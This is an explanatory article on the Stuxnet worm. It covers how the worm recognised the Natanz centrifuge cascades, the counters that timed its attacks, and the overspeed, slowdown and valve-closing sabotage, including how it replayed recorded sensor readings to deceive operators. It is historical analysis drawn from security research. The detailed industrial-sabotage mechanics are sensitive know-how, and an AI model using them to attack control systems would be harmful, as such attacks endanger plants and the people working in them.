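# Stuxnet: malware that chose its target without an operator and spread beyond it

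## What was Stuxnet, and what was it built to damage?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers built it to damage the gas centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, an underground plant in central Iran. An early version was circulating by November 2007, but security researchers did not identify the worm until 2010. By that September, it had infected about 100,000 computers.

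Stuxnet was malicious software, or malware, that changed how machinery ran, whereas most malware steals, deletes or locks up data. Its payload, the part that did the sabotage rather than spreading the worm, altered the programs of the small industrial computers that run valves and motors. Its target was a uranium plant, whose machines break easily.

### Centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Of the two main isotopes, only the lighter, uranium-235, readily sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of the metal. Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5 per cent needed for most power reactors, or the roughly 90 per cent needed for a nuclear weapon. Because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, other governments watched Iran's programme closely.

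A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a tall, thin cylinder, the rotor, about a thousand times a second in a near vacuum. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into the rotor. The spin drives the heavier molecules towards the wall slightly more strongly than the lighter ones, so the gas nearer the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One pipe draws off the richer gas (the product) and another the poorer gas (the tails).

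A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems analyst, describes the cascades at Natanz in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Centrifuges in the same stage work in parallel on shared pipes. Each stage passes its product to the stage on one side and its tails to the stage on the other, and the gas gets richer towards one end of the cascade. Until 2012 Iran used cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, the widest, which had 24 centrifuges, and the cascade narrowed to two at one end and four at the other.

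Iran's centrifuge was the IR-1, a European design of the late 1960s and early 1970s that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Langner judged that Iran never got it to run reliably. The force on the rotor wall grows with rotor speed and gas pressure, so an increase in either can break a weak rotor. A rotor also has critical speeds at which it resonates, and it can shake itself apart if it stays at one of them too long. Too much pressure can also turn the uranium hexafluoride gas solid, which at room temperature happens at about 100 millibar, a tenth of normal air pressure. Langner inferred from international inspectors' reports that the IR-1 delivered at best half of its theoretical output, probably because Iran ran it at reduced pressure to protect the rotors.

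The IR-1's main advantage was that Iran could mass-produce the machines faster than they crashed. The plant had to keep running while centrifuges failed, so Iran built what Langner calls a Cascade Protection System. Each centrifuge had three fast valves on its pipes. When a machine began to vibrate, the valves closed and isolated it, and technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. But isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure on those that remained, so Iran added an exhaust valve to each stage. When a sensor detected too much pressure, the valve opened and released gas into a dump system.

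Langner doubts that Iran could have sustained enrichment without these valves. The oldest known version of Stuxnet targeted them, while later versions targeted the speed of the rotors.

### Controllers, Step 7 and the air gap

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs, here simply "controllers") opened and closed the thousands of valves at Natanz. A controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a short program over and over, and switches valves, motors and other equipment accordingly. The valves and pressure sensors were connected to Siemens S7-417 controllers, each of which could serve up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Other controllers managed the frequency converters, the power supplies that set the speed of the centrifuge motors.

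Engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer, using Siemens software called Step 7, and then load it onto the controller, which runs it without the computer. Anyone who can tamper with the computer can tamper with what reaches the controller. Control-room staff would have trouble noticing, since they monitor the process through readings that the control system supplies. At Natanz, one screen showed each centrifuge as a green dot if it was running and a grey dot if the valves had cut it off. Grey dots were so ordinary that they appear in official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. Rotors broke so often at the plant that a few more broken ones would not by themselves have suggested sabotage.

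Langner divides an attack of this kind into three layers, each with its own weaknesses. The first is the Windows computers and networks through which the malware spreads. The second is the controllers and the devices under them, where the malware manipulates the process. The third is the physical equipment, where the damage happens. At Natanz, the weakness in that layer was the fragile centrifuge rotor. An attacker who understood only the Windows layer could have infected every computer in the building without damaging any equipment, so the makers of Stuxnet also had to understand centrifuges.

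The attackers also had to get into the plant. Plants like Natanz rely on an air gap, the separation of a network from the internet and other outside networks. But people still have to carry programs across the gap, because a controller needs a new one when engineers add a cascade, change a valve or look for a fault. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the standard technical account of the later versions, the Windows computers used to program controllers often have no connection even to the plant's internal network. Engineers then have to transfer files with a laptop or a portable drive. The separation that protects these computers is therefore also why drives keep going in and out of them. Langner counts the advice to rely on air gaps among the signs that people had not understood how Stuxnet worked.

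### The known versions

Researchers have recovered four versions. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the oldest and gives the dates of all four.

| Version | Date | What the date marks | What the version attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 November 2005 | Registration of its command-and-control servers | Centrifuge valves |
| 0.5 | 15 November 2007 | Arrival of a sample at a public malware-scanning service | Centrifuge valves |
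| 1.001 | 22 June 2009 | Compilation of the main program | Centrifuge speed |
| 1.100 | 1 March 2010 | Compilation of the main program | Centrifuge speed |
| 1.101 | 14 April 2010 | Compilation of the main program | Centrifuge speed |

A command-and-control server is an internet server that infected computers report to and can receive new code from. Compilation turns a programmer's text into a program that runs. Some of the dates are more reliable than others. The compilation timestamps for Stuxnet 0.5 are useless because most of them point to about 2001, so its dates have to come from records outside the code. The 2005 registration shows that somebody was preparing the operation by then, but not that the worm had already been released. The sample from November 2007 is firmer evidence, although no antivirus company understood at the time what it had received.

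The three later versions, together called Stuxnet 1.x, spread far more aggressively than 0.5. They also came largely from a different code base, which led McDonald and colleagues to suspect a different group of developers. There are traces of versions besides these four, but nobody has recovered them.

### Who made it

The code doesn't identify its makers, but it gives some idea of what the work required. Symantec guessed that it took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers, managers and a test installation with the same industrial hardware as the target. The makers also obtained digital certificates belonging to two companies, which let parts of the worm pass as legitimate software. All this suggests a well-funded organisation with good intelligence on Natanz.

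In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together in an operation code-named "Olympic Games", which began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama. He relied on interviews with unnamed current and former American, European and Israeli officials. Most later writers have accepted the attribution, and no serious alternative has emerged, but it still rests on those officials' accounts of secret work. Neither government had acknowledged a part in the operation by January 2024, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*.

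Stuxnet may have been the first cyberweapon to attack industrial controllers and the machines attached to them. It is often called simply the first cyberweapon, but in April 2026 SecurityWeek reported that the security firm SentinelOne had found older sabotage malware, Fast16, which was used in an attack in 2005 and may also be American. Fast16 tampered with software for high-precision calculation.

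### The reported insider

How the worm first got into Natanz is much less certain than who made it. Two rounds of Dutch reporting point to an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, but disagree about who he was and what he carried.

The first came in September 2019, when the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an AIVD agent had entered the complex in 2007 and released the virus there, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019). The Dutch trade publication Computable added that the agent had used an infected USB stick and that four people in international intelligence services had confirmed the account to the newspaper. Huib Modderkolk of de Volkskrant and the American journalist Kim Zetter, who published a parallel account in English, believed at the time that the agent was Iranian and described him as a mechanic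 for a front company.

In January 2024 de Volkskrant published a different account of who delivered Stuxnet. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) identifies the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer with business in Iran and an Iranian wife, and says the AIVD recruited him in 2005. De Volkskrant had spent two years on the story and spoken to dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch services. In this account, a water pump that van Sabben had installed at Natanz carried the malware. It is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering.

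The pump has drawn the most doubt. In SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility*, Langner objects that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". His objection is reasonable, since the worm ran on Windows and a pump does not. For the story to be true, a laptop, a drive or a set of Step 7 files would have had to arrive with the pump. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA at the time, spoke to de Volkskrant but would not confirm the pump because the matter was still classified. One of the newspaper's sources said Hayden had put the development cost at one to two billion dollars. Several security specialists find that figure hard to believe, including the blogger Graham Cluley, who asks in *Stuxnet* how anyone calculated it.

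The reports also disagree on the dates. DutchNews.nl puts the sabotage in 2007 and van Sabben's death, in a motorcycle accident near his home in Dubai, two years later. SecurityWeek reports that he died two weeks after the attack. NL Times, in 2024, dated the operation to 2008, which would fit better with a death so soon afterwards. Whichever date is right, he is unlikely to have carried one of the recovered 1.x versions, the earliest of which dates from June 2009. He more likely carried Stuxnet 0.5 or a version that has not been recovered. Stuxnet 0.5 would fit because it could spread only inside Step 7 project files, so it depended on a person to bring such a file in. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, likewise told IO+, a Dutch technology news site, that the first variant required physical access to the complex.

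The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024), interior minister De Jonge told parliament on 26 January 2024 that the law on secrecy kept him from responding on "alleged" Dutch involvement. He added in a companion answer, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024), that the government never discusses publications about intelligence operations, whether they are right or wrong. The claim that an AIVD agent had access to Natanz is reasonably well supported, given how many people de Volkskrant interviewed. The only evidence for the agent's identity is the second round of reporting, and how the malware was delivered remains unresolved.

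### The design problem

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker keeps a connection to the infected computer and uses it to look around, work out what the machine is for and send commands. An air gap prevents this, so getting a copy of Stuxnet inside was not enough. Symantec, which labelled its reconstruction of the attack as speculation, reasoned that the computer that mattered most probably had no internet access, and that the makers had therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. McDonald and colleagues reached the same view of Stuxnet 0.5. It could fetch new code where a connection existed, but its makers had no fine control over what an infected machine did.

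Stuxnet's makers had to settle in advance, in code, what a human operator would normally decide on the spot: whether this was the right plant, when to begin, and what to do to the machinery. They needed detailed plans of a secret installation to do this, because engineers configure each plant's controllers differently. They also had to allow for copies that ended up elsewhere. In a factory with the same Siemens software but no centrifuges, no operator would be there to call off the attack, so only the tests built into the code could keep the payload from running.

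## How did Stuxnet recognise its target?

Before changing a controller, Stuxnet checked whether the equipment attached to it matched a description its makers had written into the code. This target check was a fixed series of yes-or-no tests. Stuxnet 0.5 and Stuxnet 1.x attacked different controllers, so each had its own check.

Both checks ran on the Windows computer rather than on the controller. Step 7 uses a library file to read and write programs on the controller, and Stuxnet replaced this file with its own version. Symantec found that in 1.x, the replacement passed calls to 93 of the library's 109 functions straight to the original file and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read and write program blocks. This let the worm examine a controller's configuration before altering anything.

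### Counting drives in Stuxnet 1.x

Every 15 minutes, the substitute file ran through three tests:

1. The controller had to be an S7-315-2, a smaller Siemens model than the S7-417s that handled the valves.
2. Its configuration had to include a communications module called the CP 342-5. This module connects the controller to Profibus, a standard industrial network over which controllers exchange data with motors, valves and sensors.
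3. The configuration had to list at least 33 frequency converters of two makes: the NX, from Vacon of Finland, and the KFC750V3, from Fararo Paya of Tehran.

For the third test, Stuxnet counted the converters listed in the configuration, so it did not have to contact them. It recognised them by the identification number that the organisation behind Profibus gives each type of device. The total had to reach 33, in any mixture of Vacon and Fararo Paya converters. If Vacon converters were in the majority, the worm installed the attack that Symantec calls sequence A; if Fararo Paya converters were, it installed sequence B. The sequences do the same job, but the two makes exchange data in slightly different formats, so each needed its own version. Once the sequence was installed, the sabotage began only after the converters had run for long enough within a set range of speeds.

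A threshold of 33 converters is low for a plant like Natanz. In Langner's reconstruction, one S7-315 ran all the motors of a cascade through 164 converters on six Profibus segments. The attack code allowed for 31 converters on each segment. The makers may have picked 33, just above 31, so that a site with only one full segment would fail the check but a half-finished cascade would pass. Symantec doesn't explain the number.

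None of these tests is specific to uranium enrichment, since frequency converters also run motors in water systems, ventilation and gas pipelines. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, cautioned that the two makes of converter were not enough to show that Iranian centrifuge plants were the target. They were writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme. The Iranian make points to Iran, but the code did not require it. A European water company with 33 Vacon converters and the right Siemens hardware would have passed all three tests, and would then have been protected mainly by the required speed range.

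It is also uncertain whether Natanz itself passed the drive check. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found no confirmation that the plant used either make of converter. Iran had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, which converters it had installed, and it was known to have bought some from German and Turkish companies. Albright and colleagues suggest that one part of the plant, module A24, may have had too few matching converters to set off the attack, which would help to explain why it showed no obvious damage. Langner (2011) likewise wrote that outsiders could not tell whether the infected controllers at Natanz were connected to Vacon converters. The drive check therefore shows what equipment Stuxnet's makers expected to find, but it does not confirm what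 the plant had installed.

### Reading the engineers' labels in Stuxnet 0.5

The valve attack closed some valves and left others open, so it needed a far more detailed description of its target, including which centrifuge and stage each valve belonged to. Stuxnet 0.5 took this information from the plant's Step 7 project.

Engineers who program a controller label each device so that they can refer to it by name instead of by memory address. Stuxnet 0.5 first checked that the project was for a type of Siemens station that uses S7-417 controllers. It then kept only the labels that fitted a pattern loosely based on an American standard for naming instruments on plant drawings. McDonald and colleagues give the example PV-A21-8-160, which labels a valve on centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21.

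| Field | Example | Meaning | What the code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | PV | Pressure valve | One of 30 codes for valves, pressure and flow instruments, switches and status lights |
| Module | A21 | A block of cascades | A21 to A28 |
| Cascade | 8 | One cascade in that module | A letter from A to R, or two digits up to 18 |
| Device | 160 | One centrifuge in that cascade | A range that depended on the type of device |

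The hyphens could also be spaces or underscores, or be missing. The example is only a guide to the layout, because it breaks rules that McDonald and colleagues set out in the same report. Under those rules, cascade 8 would have to be written as H or 08. PV is also a code for an auxiliary valve, which serves a stage or the whole cascade, and those valves were numbered 1 to 25. A valve on a single centrifuge had other codes, such as MV or SV.

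The code accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges. The first was a three-digit number that ran straight through the cascade. The second was a four-digit number, with two digits for the stage and two for the position within it. The code checked the position against the number of centrifuges the stage was supposed to have, so it would reject a label for a fifth centrifuge in stage 3, which had only four. The third was a number from 1 to 43 followed by a letter from A to D. This matches the floor plan that Langner describes, in which the centrifuges of a cascade stood in four lines and 43 columns, with eight of the 172 places left empty. The makers may not have known which system the engineers used, or they may have known that the engineers used more than one.

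The code then checked that each cascade had valve labels for 163 or 164 centrifuges, between 2 and 25 auxiliary valves, and between 3 and 30 pressure sensors on its stages. Flow sensors and pressure sensors on individual centrifuges were optional. Each label led to an address in the controller's memory, through which the controller reads or operates the device, and the code checked that the address was the right kind for that type of device. The labels therefore identified the plant and gave the payload the addresses it would need to move the valves.

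Stuxnet 0.5 then rated each cascade, giving more points for certain devices in certain arrangements, and stored the details of the six with the highest ratings. A human attacker might have made a similar choice by looking at a plan and picking the cascades that would respond best.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says it is unclear why the payload targeted only six of the 18 cascades, but notes that limited damage would have been less likely to make the operators suspicious. Langner's description of the plant suggests a simpler explanation. Groups of six cascades shared the same feed, product and tails stations, and the payload may just have targeted the six that a single S7-417 could control.

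Whenever an engineer loaded a program onto the controller, the code marked its stored description as out of date and checked the labels again to make sure the plant still matched.

### The match with Natanz

The limits in the label check closely match one known plant, Natanz. Public accounts of the plant name modules A24, A26 and A28, and Albright and colleagues report that a module has 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades of 164. Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, gave the figure of 15 stages in a 2006 television interview.

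The number of centrifuges in each stage is stronger evidence, because few plants would share the same sequence. In Stuxnet the sequence is 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University had used Aqazadeh's remarks to calculate the best arrangement for such a cascade. In *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011), Langner compared this calculation with the data in the valve attack code, which he then had only from the 1.x versions. The two had much the same shape, but in reverse order. Glaser's end stage had six centrifuges where Stuxnet's has four, and an exact mirror image would put the widest stage at number 11 instead of 10. Langner nevertheless thought the resemblance too close to be a coincidence.

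Langner then found better evidence than a calculation in a photograph of Ahmadinejad's visit. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet a 'perfect match' to Iran nuclear facility, photo reveals*, he could see how the centrifuges were grouped from the green dots on a screen in the photograph, and the grouping matched the code. Later footage of Iranian screens shows labels such as EP-4108 for a valve and PT-4110 for a pressure sensor. Both prefixes are on Stuxnet's list of 30. The labels on the screens have no module field, so they are not the complete labels that the code searched for, but they show that the engineers used the same abbreviations.

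The evidence that Stuxnet 0.5 was meant for Natanz is therefore much stronger than the evidence from the drive check. Another factory might well have 33 Vacon converters, but it is very unlikely to have 164 centrifuge valves in this arrangement, with labels from A21 to A28.

### What happened when a plant failed the check

The tests controlled only what Stuxnet did to controllers, so a computer that failed the check stayed infected. On an ordinary office computer without Step 7, the 1.x versions still installed themselves, hid their files and kept spreading. On an engineer's computer at the wrong plant, the worm also replaced the library file, but it did not interfere with any S7-315 that failed the tests. Because the routine kept running, Stuxnet could find no match while a contractor's laptop was at one site and then find one at the next.

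The clean-up advice reflects this, with CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, giving separate instructions for infected machines that run Siemens software and those that do not. Siemens's figures also suggest that the check worked as a filter. Siemens (2021) counted more than 10,000 infected computers in general, 24 with its automation software, and no damaged plants. According to an earlier company statement in Automation World's *Siemens Provides Stuxnet Update*, the virus had turned up at 15 plants by late August 2010, about a third of them in Germany, and had not affected production at any of them. Siemens told customers on its support site, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *IT*, that the virus became active only in plants with a specific configuration.

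Siemens had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, and it could count only the cases it heard about. It had stopped selling these controllers to Iran years earlier, so Natanz was unlikely to report a fault to it. The figures are therefore not evidence about the target, but they are fairly good evidence about other plants, since a factory whose motors had started changing speed for no apparent reason would probably have complained.

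The larger S7-417 controllers were a partial exception. The 1.x versions still contained most of the valve attack but no working target check for it. When an engineer with an infected computer updated the program on any S7-417, the worm tried to build its description of the cascades and failed because a function was missing. It ignored the failure and copied its blocks onto the controller without checking for particular equipment. Symantec concluded that these blocks never ran, since the step to start them depended on the same missing function. There was still a small risk that the worm would disrupt the process by accident. If the plant's own program used a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the worm could change three bytes in it, which might affect the process.

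Langner disputed in 2011 that the makers had deliberately disabled this code. He thought the seemingly missing data might belong to the attacked plant's own program. In his laboratory, the worm also kept searching controllers for another of its own blocks, which would make little sense if it had never put one there. He also criticised Siemens for leaving the S7-417 code out of a presentation, because plant owners might have infections that nobody had identified. The discovery of Stuxnet 0.5 largely settled the argument in Symantec's favour, because that version builds the disputed data block itself, using a function that 1.x lacks. By 2013 Langner, too, wrote that the later versions contained the valve attack but no longer executed it.

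### How a built-in description goes out of date

Stuxnet's coded description of the plant was accurate only while the plant stayed the same. Langner thought the valve attack was so over-engineered that any configuration change could have made it ineffective, or crashed the controller's program and exposed the operation. Iran dropped the 164-centrifuge layout in 2012 and later had cascades of 174. A control-room screen from 2012 also shows extra valves that would let operators shut off some stages. Langner says changes like these would have made the valve attack useless, and that the attackers must have expected this.

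Checking the labels again after every update was only a partial remedy. The code could detect that the plant no longer matched its description, but it could not work out the new arrangement and adjust to it. An operator controlling the malware who found ten more centrifuges in a cascade would have changed a few numbers and continued, whereas Stuxnet 0.5 needed a new version from its makers. The description lasted long enough because the makers had set this version to stop spreading in July 2009, well before the layout changed.

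Stuxnet's developers had also allowed for some expansion of the plant. The sample of Stuxnet 0.5 dates from November 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first module, A24. Work on the cascades of A26 was under way by early 2008, and A28 came later. The code accepted every label from A21 to A28, so it could recognise parts of the plant that did not yet exist. The three numbering systems gave it similar leeway.

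Adding ten centrifuges to a cascade would not have affected the drive check in 1.x, which required 33 or more converters, but a change of supplier could have defeated it. Iran, which had to buy much of its equipment where it could, had several suppliers. The looser test was more likely to keep working after changes at Natanz, but also more likely to match a plant that had nothing to do with uranium. The makers had to choose between these risks before release, without knowing what Iran would buy or build next.

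### What the makers had to know

Some of the description was public. Anyone could have learned the number of stages from Aqazadeh's interview, and a good physicist could have estimated the shape of the cascade from it. The control room photograph dates from 2008, after the first sample, so it cannot have helped with Stuxnet 0.5.

Writing the two checks also required secret information: which Siemens controllers ran the valves and which ran the motors, what communications modules they used, who had made the frequency converters, and how the engineers named their devices. Iran had not let even the IAEA inspectors who visited the plant see the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers, so Stuxnet's makers must have had better information on these points than the inspectors did. Siemens also concluded that the work required inside knowledge of the plant.

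The attackers' knowledge of the labels is the hardest part to explain if they had no access to the plant's own files. Satellite pictures and purchase records might reveal a building or a shipment of converters, but not whether an engineer had typed A21 or which letters stood for a valve. A copy of a Step 7 project would have contained both the labels and the hardware configuration. Symantec suggested that an insider might have stolen the design documents, or an earlier version of Stuxnet or other malware might have retrieved them.

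## How did Stuxnet decide when to attack, and what did it do then?

Once a plant had passed the target check, Stuxnet put its code on the controller. The code didn't interfere with any machinery until a set of operating conditions, called the trigger, had been met. Unlike the target check, the trigger ran on the controller and used live readings from the equipment.

The speed attack and the valve attack were both state machines, programs that are always in one of a few numbered states, each with its own job and its own rule for moving to another state. A washing machine works in much the same way. It fills until the water reaches a certain level, washes for a set time and then drains. This design suited code that its makers could not expect to reach, because it needs no operator between steps.

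### Counting towards the speed attack

The speed attack of Stuxnet 1.x began in state 1, in which the infected controller monitored the output frequency that each frequency converter reported. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the code added the number of readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) to a counter once a minute. It added at most 60 a minute, although a controller with six full network segments of 31 converters could supply 186.

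The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At the full rate, the wait was:

- 2,299,104 − 1,187,136 = 1,111,968 readings
- 1,111,968 ÷ 60 = 18,532.8 minutes
- 18,532.8 ÷ 1,440 = 12.87 days

Symantec gives the figure as 12.8 days, apparently dropping the last digit. After the first attack the counter restarted from zero, so each later wait lasted 26.6 days. It is not clear why the makers started the first count just over halfway.

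The counter measured time spent running at the right speed, so a cascade that was idle or still under construction added nothing to it. A small installation would also have taken longer to reach the first attack. If each converter supplied one reading a minute, as the maximum of 186 implies, a plant with the minimum 33 converters would have taken about 23 days.

In state 2, the code waited two hours. In states 3 and 4, the controller sent the sabotage commands, and in state 5 it cleared its stored readings and went back to state 1. If an error occurred, usually because the controller's main program had taken more than 13 seconds to run, the code went to state 0 and started a five-hour timer.

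An S7-315 controller could also skip the wait. When one began its attack, the infected Windows computer set a flag in the other S7-315s connected to that computer, and they began almost at once. Langner calculates that this could have synchronised up to six cascades if Natanz monitored its motors with WinCC, Siemens's control-room software. He could not find a WinCC screen in any footage of the control rooms, though the software may have been running elsewhere in the plant.

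### What the motors were told to do

The sabotage commands changed the maximum frequency stored in each converter and set the converter to run at that maximum. An IR-1 motor turns once per cycle, so multiplying the frequency by 60 gives its speed in revolutions per minute (rpm).

| Setting | Frequency (Hz) | Speed (rpm) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed the trigger counted | 807 | 48,420 |
| Speed at which Iran often ran the IR-1 | 1,007 | 60,420 |
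| Normal speed according to A. Q. Khan | 1,050 | 63,000 |
| Design speed, restored after the slowdown | 1,064 | 63,840 |
| Highest speed the trigger counted | 1,210 | 72,600 |
| Overspeed command | 1,410 | 84,600 |
| Slowdown command | 2 | 120 |

In its first attack, Stuxnet commanded the converters to drive the rotors at 84,600 rpm, about a third above normal, for 15 minutes. The plant's own program then took over again. About 27 days later, Stuxnet commanded the converters to slow the rotors towards 120 rpm for 50 minutes, then return them to the normal 63,840 rpm. It alternated the two attacks for as long as the trigger conditions kept recurring.

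The overspeed run put extra force on the rotor wall. The slowdown run relied on the rotor's critical speeds. The IR-1 normally spins faster than some of them, so a rotor that slows far enough and then speeds up again passes through them twice. Langner notes that the rotor can break each time.

The rotors probably never reached the commanded speeds. Albright and colleagues calculated that the code set Vacon converters to accelerate by 0.3525 Hz per second for most of the overspeed run. At that rate a rotor gains about 317 Hz in 15 minutes, which would take it from 1,007 Hz to 1,324 Hz, or from 1,064 Hz to 1,381 Hz. They put the mechanical limit of the aluminium rotor at 1,400 to 1,432 Hz, so the run would have ended a little short of certain destruction. They add that a rotor might still break on the way up if it passed through another resonance. For the slowdown run they estimated a drop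 of less than 200 Hz, which would leave the rotors turning at roughly 50,000 rpm. Langner's description of centrifuges brought almost to a standstill may therefore fit the commanded speed better than the actual one.

At the full counting rate, a controller would have gone through 13 or 14 runs a year, and the sabotage would have taken only about seven and a half hours in total.

### A factory that runs its motors at 50 Hz

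Suppose a factory has the right Siemens controller and communications module and 40 Vacon converters, but runs its motors at 50 Hz. The factory would pass the target check, and an infected engineer's computer would install sequence A, the Vacon version of the attack, on the controller.

The code would then start in state 1 and read the frequencies. All 40 converters would report 50, far below 807, so the counter would stay at 1,187,136. The result would be the same if the converters reported in tenths of a hertz, because the code treated only numbers above 1,210 as tenths. It would read 500 as 500 Hz, which is still too low. The two-hour delay would never begin, and Stuxnet would send no sabotage commands. The factory's own program would keep running, with Stuxnet's code running before it in every cycle.

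The factory would still be infected, and no trigger rule would make the code stop checking. If the owners later installed motors that ran at 1,000 Hz, the count would begin. That would be unusual, since few applications use such speeds, according to Symantec. The United States also controls exports of certain converters that operate above 600 Hz, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) points out in *Stuxnet News*.

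The synchronising flag left a gap in this protection. If the same Windows computer also served a second production line whose motors ran within the expected range, an attack on that line would set the flag in the 50 Hz line's controller too. That controller would then skip its own count, and therefore the test that had kept the line safe.

The way the code handled units could also lead it to attack converters running well below its target range. Converters that ran at 100 Hz and reported in tenths would send the number 1,000. Because 1,000 is below 1,210, the code would read it as 1,000 Hz and count it. With 40 converters, the sabotage would begin after about 19 days, and the overspeed command of 1,410 would reach the motors as 141 Hz. This follows from the rule as Symantec describes it, not from a test on real equipment, but it suggests that the trigger was a weaker safeguard than its range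 of 807 to 1,210 Hz implies.

### The steady plant that the valve attack required

The older valve attack had a much more demanding trigger. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 left state 0 only when the enrichment process had settled down, which could take about 30 days. It required all of the following:

- No auxiliary valve had changed position during 300 successive snapshots of the plant.
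- Every cascade had been running for at least three days or was shut down.
- At least one cascade had been running for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days.
- Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had opened in the previous two days.
- Most of the pressure readings associated with the auxiliary valves were within an expected range.

The code also checked whether most of the valves on individual centrifuges were open or closed.

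If the code added up the running times of only the six cascades it had selected, the 297-day threshold would never have made a difference. For the six to reach that total, at least one must have run for more than 49 days, and it would already have passed the 35-day test. The makers may have left a redundant rule in the program, or the published description may be missing a detail.

The condition about three to seven valves makes more sense if Langner is right about what those valves did. McDonald and colleagues thought some of the auxiliary valves controlled the flow into each stage. Langner objected that the first 15 were the stages' exhaust valves. On a control-room screen from 2010, the arrows beside them always point out of the centrifuges, towards a separate collecting pipe. In a plant as unreliable as Natanz, it would be normal for a few of these valves to open every two days. If none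 opened, the plant might not be operating, and if many did, it might already be in trouble.

The attack was also easier to hide when the plant was running steadily. The code recorded the instrument readings and then showed the recording to the operators during the attack. A recording made while a cascade was starting up would soon have looked wrong.

### Closing the valves

When the conditions held, the code went through the remaining states in order.

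| State | What the code did | When it moved on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Stored the readings coming into the controller | After 21 snapshots, one second apart |
| 2. Close valves | Began replaying the recording and shut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade | After closing the valves |
| 3. Measure | Reopened the stage at one end of a single cascade to get a low pressure reading for later replay | After taking the reading |
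| 4. Wait for pressure | Let gas build up in the centrifuges that were still open | At a pressure limit or a time limit |
| 5. Open auxiliary valves | Opened all of them except numbers 17, 18 and 20 | After at least 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 6. Hold | Continued the replay and blocked any changes | After 6 minutes 58 seconds |
| 7. Finish | Cleared its data | Returned to state 0 |

In state 2, the code closed every centrifuge in the two stages at each end of the cascade and most of those in between, but none in stage 10, where fresh gas came in. Gas could therefore enter but not leave through the usual outlets. In the partly closed stages, the code started from a random centrifuge and closed the next ones in order, so successive attacks would not always isolate the same machines.

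Each stage's exhaust valve should have released the excess gas. A separate pressure controller opened the valve automatically, so blocking commands from the main controller would not have kept it shut. Langner thinks the code altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the pressure controllers registered normal pressure and left the valves shut. He calls this an assumption, but it would explain how the pressure could rise without the valves opening.

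State 4 ended when the pressure near the feed stage was more than five times its expected value and at least 280 units above it. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (about 27 to 40 millibar). Five times that is 133 to 200 millibar, a range that includes the pressure at which the Institute calculated the gas turns solid at 27 °C, about 173 millibar. An uneven deposit of solid on the wall can unbalance a rotor and make it hit its casing. The Institute thought an attack could destroy up to 30 of the 54 centrifuges left open in a cascade, or all 54 if those in the feed stage failed too. The 110 closed centrifuges were also at risk, because the gas trapped inside them would keep circulating and heating up.

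State 4 also had time limits. If the pressure never rose far enough, the code left this state 46 minutes after most kinds of change to an auxiliary valve, or after two hours and three minutes in which no centrifuge valve had moved. The longer limit also applied if at least four centrifuge valves had moved from their recorded positions. These rules let the code end an attack that was not going as planned without an operator.

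In state 5 the code opened most of the auxiliary valves. The Institute identified 15 of them as connections to the dump line and thought that opening the valves emptied the gas from the cascade into a cooled tank. If so, the attack ended by relieving the pressure it had built up.

### What the operators saw

During the valve attack, the code showed the control room the same 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop, which would have repeated about 350 times in a two-hour attack. It also sent these false readings to the alarm software and to the plant's own control program. That program kept issuing commands, but they no longer reached the valves. Symantec found that the code also blocked operators from changing valve settings by hand.

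Langner found this replay only in the valve attack, and he says that, as written, it would not have worked on the smaller S7-315 controller. Many accounts also attribute it to the speed attack, which Langner, who helped make the replay famous, calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The speed attack instead suspended the plant's program. Monitoring software read speeds from the controller's memory, and nothing updated those values during the suspension, so the screen would have kept showing the last values from before the attack.

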